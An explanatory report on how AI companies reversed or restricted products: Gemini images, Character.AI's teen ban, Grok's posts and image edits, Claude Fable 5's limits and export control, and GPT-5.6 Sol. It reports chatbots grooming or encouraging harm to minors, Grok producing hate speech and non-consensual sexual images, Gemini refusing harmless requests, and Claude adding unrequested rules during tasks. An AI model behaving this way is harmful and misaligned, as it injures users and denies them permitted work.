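Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, people were sharing pictures it had made of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and complaining that it refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Conservative commentators took the pictures as proof of political bias at Google, as did Elon Musk, who owns the company behind Grok. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The pictures went viral that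 same week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search and advertising businesses. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He called the results "embarrassing and wrong", which is more direct about reputation than anything OpenAI published on the flattering GPT-4o update.

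Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $90 billion in market value on Monday 26 February, when its shares fell by more than 4%. Google had paused the feature four days earlier, so the fall cannot have caused that decision, though accounts of the episode often link the two. The fall may have affected Google's later response. The next day Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's answers were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better checks before launches.

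On the day of the fall, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped the feature would return within a few weeks. Six months later, on 28 August, Google announced that a new image model, Imagen 3, would let Gemini draw people again. Subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan and business customers got early access, in English only. Google still ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of children, and very violent or sexual scenes.

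No regulator or court had ordered the pause, and there is no sign that customers were cancelling, so the timing suggests that public ridicule with a strong political element prompted it. Raghavan thanked users for their feedback, and the people posting the images had presumably made them with Gemini. But many were testing it to expose a fault, as people did with GPT-4o a year later.

Google acted cautiously when it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, but this also took the feature away from users with ordinary requests. Half of the complaint was that Gemini refused too much, so the fix Google promised was partly what users had asked for. The version that came back in August drew people again, with stricter published limits on which people it would draw.

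### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with the personality of a fictional character, a celebrity or anyone else. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat by 25 November. It immediately limited them to two hours a day, to be reduced in steps, and introduced new age checks, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025).

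Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversation with its chatbots. In December two Texas families sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Three more families, two in Colorado and one in New York, sued on 15 September 2025 (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The next day Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son.

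Regulators and legislators became involved in the same weeks. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to hand over information going back to January 2022 about their companion chatbots. Such an order can lead to enforcement but doesn't itself require a company to change its product. In mid-October California enacted a law on companion chatbots that requires certain safeguards for minors but doesn't ban them from chatting. On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would ban AI companions for all minors.

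The senators' announcement probably did not cause the ban, since a company is unlikely to design a four-week phase-out and a new age check overnight, although Character.AI may have known that the bill was coming. After the first lawsuits, the company had added milder protections, including a tool for parents, filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and notices about time spent. It closed the chats only when more families had sued and both federal regulators and Congress were paying attention.

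Character.AI and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, explained the change differently. In its announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company referred to news reports and questions from regulators, and said it had weighed "feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents". Anand, who became chief executive that year, told TIME in November that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He credited new research on the effects of long-term chatbot use, some of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, and pointed out that Garcia's case began before he took the job.

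Both may have been sincere, but a company defending itself in court has a strong reason not to say that lawsuits made it change its product. OpenAI had the same reason with GPT-4o. The announcement is better evidence because the company had less to gain by crediting regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also reported that the decision followed growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.

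No judge or agency had ordered the ban. JD Supra's *Social Links* called Character.AI the first major platform to act before a judge forced it to. It also called the ban partial, because under-18s could still create characters and read their old chats. They also kept a feed of AI-generated videos and gained Stories, a guided form of interactive fiction. The Kentucky Attorney General objected in a complaint filed on 8 January 2026 that Stories let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots.

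#### Teenagers' protest

Many teenagers were upset. Olga Lopez, 13, said she was losing "the memories I had with these bots", and another teenager wrote on Reddit of crying for days, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Some had used the chatbots for comfort when they could not talk to friends or a therapist. A few teenagers on Reddit, though, thought the company was right.

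Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that cutting teenagers off could put some at risk of suicide or self-harm, and asked the state to warn parents. A Character.AI spokesperson told KQED (*AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*) that the company was phasing the change in slowly for this reason, had consulted experts in teen safety and had given users lists of mental health resources. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice, more than GPT-4o's subscribers received in August 2025 or February 2026, and much more than Replika's users got. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but said Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly disabling access for children who had become dependent on it.

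Character.AI did not restore the chats after the protest. Anand said the decision had not been very hard. He told TIME he was "pretty sure" typed chat would return for minors once the technology improved, but in The Media Brain's 2026 *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he said users still had to be verified as 18 or over to chat with a bot. He also supported the senators' bill, which would stop teenagers from moving to less careful competitors and would hold those competitors to a restriction Character.AI had already accepted.

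Replika's users had shown that grief over a lost companion can lead a company to reverse a change. Character.AI's case was different partly because the grieving users were minors. A 13-year-old can't easily argue, as an adult subscriber can, that she paid for a feature and is entitled to judge its risks. Yielding to her would also have given the families' lawyers new evidence. The teenagers' distress could even count against them, since it showed the dependence that the lawsuits alleged.

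#### What the ban cost

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The published figures do not support the conclusion that giving up its young users caused the bankruptcy.

Under 10% of users said they were minors, according to a copy of the Verge article *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, so the ban directly affected about 2 million of 20 million monthly users. The real number was unknown because children can lie about their age. Anand had told TechCrunch that earlier protections had already driven away much of the company's under-18 audience and that he expected more to leave, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

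The most detailed financial record is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who was chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports its main figures. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives some financial figures from before the ban.

| | Before the ban | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February 2025) | About 12 million |
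| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Total monthly revenue | About $2.5 million (mid-2025) | $5.3 million (August) |
| Monthly operating loss | Not published | $8–9 million (August) |

The fall of 8 million users is four times the number who had said they were minors. Unless a large share of the supposed adults were children, other causes must account for most of the fall. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a user revolt on Reddit over advertisements, usage limits, frustrating guardrails and a smaller choice of models. Rijo also notes that the declaration does not make clear whether the company counted the 12 million before or after it shut minors out.

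Revenue roughly doubled over the same period, helped by advertising and more marketing of subscriptions, though it might have grown faster without the ban. If the ban cut revenue by a third, which is probably a large overestimate, August's revenue would have been about $8 million without it instead of $5.3 million. The company would still have lost more than $5 million that month, even if the extra users had cost nothing to serve.

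Computing costs were the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's reading of the declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, which was more than its entire revenue. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs. It had been looking for a buyer or new funding since the summer of 2025, before it announced the ban.

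The lawsuits and regulators also hurt Character.AI by scaring off investors, according to the declaration. Closing the chats to minors did not remove the legal risk, because the claims concerned earlier harm. Character.AI settled several of the families' suits in early 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

State officials kept up their pressure during the bankruptcy. On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that a sale would have to meet nine conditions, including effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they counted 2.1 million US accounts whose owners said they were under 18. On 2 December the company named the winning bidder,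 which had offered over $32 million for the app (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company said that the service would continue and that minors' accounts and data would not pass to the buyer. The sale still needed the court's approval.

Lawsuits and the prospect of regulation were therefore the decisive pressure for the ban, and they pushed the company towards caution. Regulators seem to have changed the outcome, not just its timing. On its own, the company had added filters and tools for parents, and it had no commercial reason to give up a group it described as part of its core audience.

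### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompt after an unauthorised edit in May 2025, so outsiders could see some of what changed in July. Musk had complained in June that Grok was repeating the views of the established media, and promised to fix it. Around 6 July xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames.

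xAI deleted the instruction the same day. It said that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok published it. Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please.

On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different technical account. It blamed an update to code, separate from the underlying model, that fed instructions to the Grok account on X. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made Grok repeat the extremist views of users it replied to. The tone instruction resembles one in ChatGPT's prompt to match the user's "vibe", which OpenAI removed in April 2025. xAI has not shown how much each instruction contributed, and outsiders could not test its account because the published prompt was only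 part of the system.

Authorities acted only after xAI had deleted the instruction, so their actions don't explain the first correction. On 9 July a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content after insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI also faced little visible commercial pressure. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

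Public scandal was the decisive pressure, and it outweighed Musk's wish for a less politically correct chatbot. xAI had acted similarly in February, when it removed an instruction soon after users found and published it. The reversal made Grok more cautious, but only by withdrawing an instruction that had been in force for about two days. Musk kept his broader aim of making Grok less like its rivals.

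### Grok's altered pictures of real people, January 2026

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit images posted on the site. People began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against X, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

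X responded in stages while governments acted around it.

| Date in January 2026 | Government action | Response by X |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | India gives X 72 hours to act; Britain's Ofcom demands an explanation | Warns users who make illegal content |
| 9 | | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
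| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Stops Grok on X editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
| 26 | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to have a service blocked.

The second-to-last step in January went much further than the paywall. X said that the new block applied to paying subscribers too, and that it would stop people generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal. X tied part of the restriction to each country's law, which a company acting purely on principle would have little reason to do. This is strong evidence that the law shaped what X did, as well as when.

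Public outrage began immediately but led only to warnings and the paywall. In August 2025, Grok's video tool had drawn criticism for a "spicy" setting that made sexualised videos of celebrities, but xAI kept the setting and no country blocked the service. In January there were more victims, many of them private citizens, and governments were more willing to act.

Musk's statements also suggest that X did not change its mind voluntarily. On 9 January he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, and a few days later he said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even so, X announced the wider block on 14 January. X may already have been working on filters, since such a block takes time to build, and in that case the regulators brought the block forward. But without the regulators, it is hard to explain why the block covered paying customers and had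 geographical limits.

The changes made Grok more restrictive, but the new limits did not always work. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in the following weeks, it still turned photographs of colleagues into sexualised images, in some cases after they had told it that the person did not consent. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks of blocking Grok, after X gave assurances.

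### What a paid restriction says about motive

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so its critics could say it was selling people their old companion. X's paywall on 9 January was stranger because it restricted a harmful use but left it available to anyone who subscribed. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service and was insulting to victims.

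X later defended payment as a safeguard that helps to hold abusers accountable. This is partly true, because a subscriber has usually given a name and a payment card, and a charge stops people who would misuse a free tool on impulse. Fewer people could make the images, so there were probably fewer of them. But payment did not help a woman whose photograph a subscriber had altered, and nobody had to identify the subscriber before the picture appeared.

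The scope of the paywall is a better clue to X's motive. It covered requests made to Grok in public on X, but free users could still edit images in the separate Grok app and on its website. If X had mainly wanted accountability or subscriptions, it would have closed those routes too. It restricted the place where journalists, ministers and victims could see the results, which suggests that it wanted to reduce the visible scandal quickly with little harm to the product.

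In August 2024, by contrast, Google applied its limits on identifiable people, children and sexual scenes to every customer, and used payment only to decide who could use the restored feature first. Starting with a smaller group makes it easier to catch faults before hundreds of millions of people see them, and giving paying customers early access gives people a reason to subscribe. Google's conduct does not show which of these mattered more.

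X kept the payment requirement when it added its wider block on 14 January. Even subscribers were no longer allowed to have Grok on X undress a stranger, so the company's argument about accountability was more plausible than it had been five days earlier.

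## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: one reversal after user complaints, one by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within about two days it apologised for a hidden limit on the model's help with AI research and made the limit visible. On Friday evening it withdrew the model for all users, because the US government had ordered the company to block access by foreign nationals. The model came back on 1 July with a stricter filter.

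Fable 5 has the same trained weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

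### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted requests about building advanced AI, such as those about the software for training large models, the computing systems that run the training, and the design of AI chips. It did not mention this restriction in the announcement but disclosed it in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety tests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted Anthropic's statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

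Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Anthropic said it could weaken the model by altering the user's prompt before the model processed it, by applying steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it writes, or by adding a small set of extra trained weights that changes its behaviour. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened the model or the model had made a mistake.

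Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. For example, if they sent 1% of all requests (an invented figure), about 3% of their requests would get a weakened answer. Nobody would be notified, so researchers anywhere had reason to suspect that the limit had caused a bad answer.

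Anthropic had two reasons for the limit. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It also feared helping other developers build AI as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the motive might be part safety and part competition, and legitimate either way.

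Many researchers disagreed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted critics from across the field, among them a former Anthropic employee who had helped lead its work on an AI scientist. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, attacked the safety reasoning, writing that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

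Other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run filters that tell users when they are triggered, even if the filters are frustrating, but called the hidden limit the damaging part.

### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

"We made the wrong tradeoff," Anthropic told reporters, and it apologised. It gave up the secrecy and kept the restriction.

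| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about building frontier AI | Restricted | Still restricted |
| Model that answers | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| Notice to users of Anthropic's apps | None | Every time |
| Requests through the API | Weakened answer | Refused with a reason, unless the developer has opted in to Opus 4.8 |

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction too. He also quoted Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding it. The company said users can probe a visible filter by trying new wordings until one gets through, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said it could target a hidden filter more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives.

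The reversal gave users the openness they had asked for but made the restriction somewhat blunter. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Researchers caught by the filter now get Opus 4.8's best effort instead of a deliberately poor answer from Fable. But some people with harmless requests probably now get the older model too, when the hidden version would have given them a normal answer from Fable.

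While developing the hidden limit, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5's answers raised various concerns, and early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress. Anthropic says it had resolved the central concerns by launch, and that Mythos 5 prefers the visible version. These interviews do not explain the reversal, because Anthropic still launched the hidden version after conducting them.

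The researchers' public protest explains the reversal. No court or regulator was involved in this change, and Anthropic moved about as fast as OpenAI did when it promised to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025. Lost revenue is a less likely reason, because the limit affected so little traffic. But the critics had influence with developers, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

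Another complaint from the same week did not lead to a reversal. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable's prompts and answers for 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for that reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, which cites The Verge. Anthropic kept the rule because it uses the data to detect attempts to get round its safeguards, and it acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers. Anthropic gave up less when it stopped hiding its restriction on the model, because that restriction stayed in place.

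### November 2026: a limit built into training

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude models would try to "sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. He had become so frustrated that he built a tool to send the work to rival models instead. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) covered the dispute.

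Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", when the model is answering users. But he wrote that "we limited some AI research skills in training" for Fable 5.2, the latest version. One example was "kernel work", which probably means writing the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. As a result, Fable 5.2 was roughly as capable in these areas as Opus 5.5, a less powerful model.

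The hidden limit in June weakened a capable model's answers to selected requests, and Anthropic could remove it within days. If a limit set in training leaves a model without a skill, Anthropic would have to train the model further to restore it. Such a limit also flags no requests, so the June promise that users would see the restriction every time it applied cannot cover it, and users depend on Anthropic to tell them about it. However, a limit set in training treats all customers alike, and the model still gives the best answer it can.

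Other users' complaints had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Some readers were more troubled by Keeper's product than by Claude's behaviour. On 27 November Arbus wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Anthropic thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and Anthropic was working to reduce the problem.

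Overcaution plausibly explains Kozloski's case, since a dating app does not compete with Anthropic. It is a less convincing explanation for Schirano's, where a trained limit might also play a part. Neither man ran a controlled test, and a bad result can come from an ordinary error, a self-made rule or a missing skill. Arbus pointed out that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated June system card. They had some reason for suspicion, though, because Anthropic had once planned to do what they now accused it of. Arbus offered explanations and a workaround but did not say Anthropic would undo the trained limit.

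### How an export control switched off a model

The US government became involved on Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable's launch, when Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a weakness in the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter himself, and that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

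On Friday officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told him he was making a "bad decision". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Anthropic kept them running until the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

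The order was decisive, since officials had already asked for the withdrawal and failed to get it. Amazon's warning started the process, but Anthropic considered the finding minor and would not have withdrawn the model over it.

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. US rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

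The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Cutting off Americans was formally Anthropic's decision, but the company had little real choice because it faced penalties for any mistake.

Nolan described this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the legal basis was also new. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

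The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Companies had relied on three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which took the opposite view, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department treat such use as an export. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his order applied to every foreign national.

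### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

The government's argument depended on how capable Fable is without its safeguards. Without them, Fable is the same model as Mythos, and Anthropic had at first considered models of that class too dangerous to release to the public. A gap in Fable's safeguards could therefore matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached Mythos's level.

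Officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark also quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly".

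Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another worry, a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the government had learned of this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject with the company.

Anthropic disputed the evidence on the day of the order. The letter contained no specifics, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one potential weakness. The company distinguished a narrow weakness, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal weakness in Fable. Anthropic had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

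Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It argued that if every narrow weakness justified a recall, AI companies could hardly release new models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection.

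Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral reader, but her assessment agrees with Anthropic's later tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models had matched the report's results, and that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

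If that description of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's own testers undermined the case for the order. But they reached that view after two weeks of work, and officials on 12 June had only a day. The officials could reasonably argue that nobody yet knew how far the weakness extended, and that a short pause would do less harm than a mistake. Anthropic's best reply is that a company cannot sensibly judge a threat in 90 minutes if the government will not describe it.

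Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. He confirmed there had been no interagency review, which such letters do not require. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

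Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for an earlier dispute. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused contract terms that would allow "all lawful purposes". Ball said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which suggests that its concern went beyond one company, though the earlier dispute may have made both sides less willing to compromise on 12 June.

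### What Anthropic gave to get Fable back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove said the group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, referring to the risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

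| | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all customers | Available | Suspended | Suspended | Available, with a stricter filter |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | Available to Glasswing partners | Suspended | Restored | Available |
| Mythos 5, foreign Glasswing partners | Available | Suspended | Suspended | Still waiting |

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

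It also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
- quick notice of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse
- staff teams and computing capacity for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

These promises partly extended existing cooperation, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But Lutnick made them a condition of the model's return. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

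Bove pointed out that the company also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public, and investors would worry that the government could turn off the company's models at will.

The two sides disagreed about how serious one weakness was and had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic is therefore drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a weakness by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily somebody could find the technique. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and the technique unlocked only one behaviour. A government could still judge the same finding differently, but it would have to say which score it disputed.

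The order moved Fable sharply towards caution, and when the model returned to customers it was still more restricted than before, blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic never accepted that the original safeguards were inadequate, so by its own reasoning it gave users a worse filter to satisfy the government.

### What customers could do about the order

Customers had no notice of the suspension and nobody to appeal to. User complaints had led Anthropic to change the AI research limit that same week, but complaining about the suspension was pointless because the company already agreed with its customers. They could use Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, or move to a competitor.

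At launch, Anthropic promised to include Fable in its main subscription plans for two weeks, until 22 June, before charging extra, but subscribers got less than four days. When the model came back, Anthropic included it for another week, capped at half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable to build and run its software, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers. Legion also had employees in Canada, whom the order would have barred from using Fable even if Anthropic had managed to keep it available to Americans. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*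 reports Legion's complaint that each day without the model disrupted its product and operations.

Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether the Commerce Department can treat access to an AI model as an export. A government can avoid a decision each time by lifting such an order within weeks, because few lawsuits reach a ruling that quickly.

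Congress also responded too late to affect the outcome for Fable. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress questioned Lutnick about what they called a significant new application of export controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Italy, by contrast, published its reasons for the 2023 order against Replika.

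The order was directed at people outside the United States, yet they had the least recourse. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries can unplug infrastructure they control. European politicians proposed building their own AI as a remedy, but that would take years.

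### GPT-5.6 Sol: a release the government approved

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, and gave it only to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback on them. The administration approved a general release on 9 July.

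OpenAI withdrew nothing, so this was not a reversal like Fable's, but it shows what the government could get by asking. OpenAI's tests had found that Sol could identify the building blocks of an attack on the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working one, which left it below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The company still thought that uncertainty about the model justified a phased release, so it might have staged the launch to some extent anyway. But it objected to the government's role in choosing customers and did not want that to become the "long-term default".

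Sam Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer questions. The process went beyond the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which invited companies to share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release but did not provide for officials to vet each customer.

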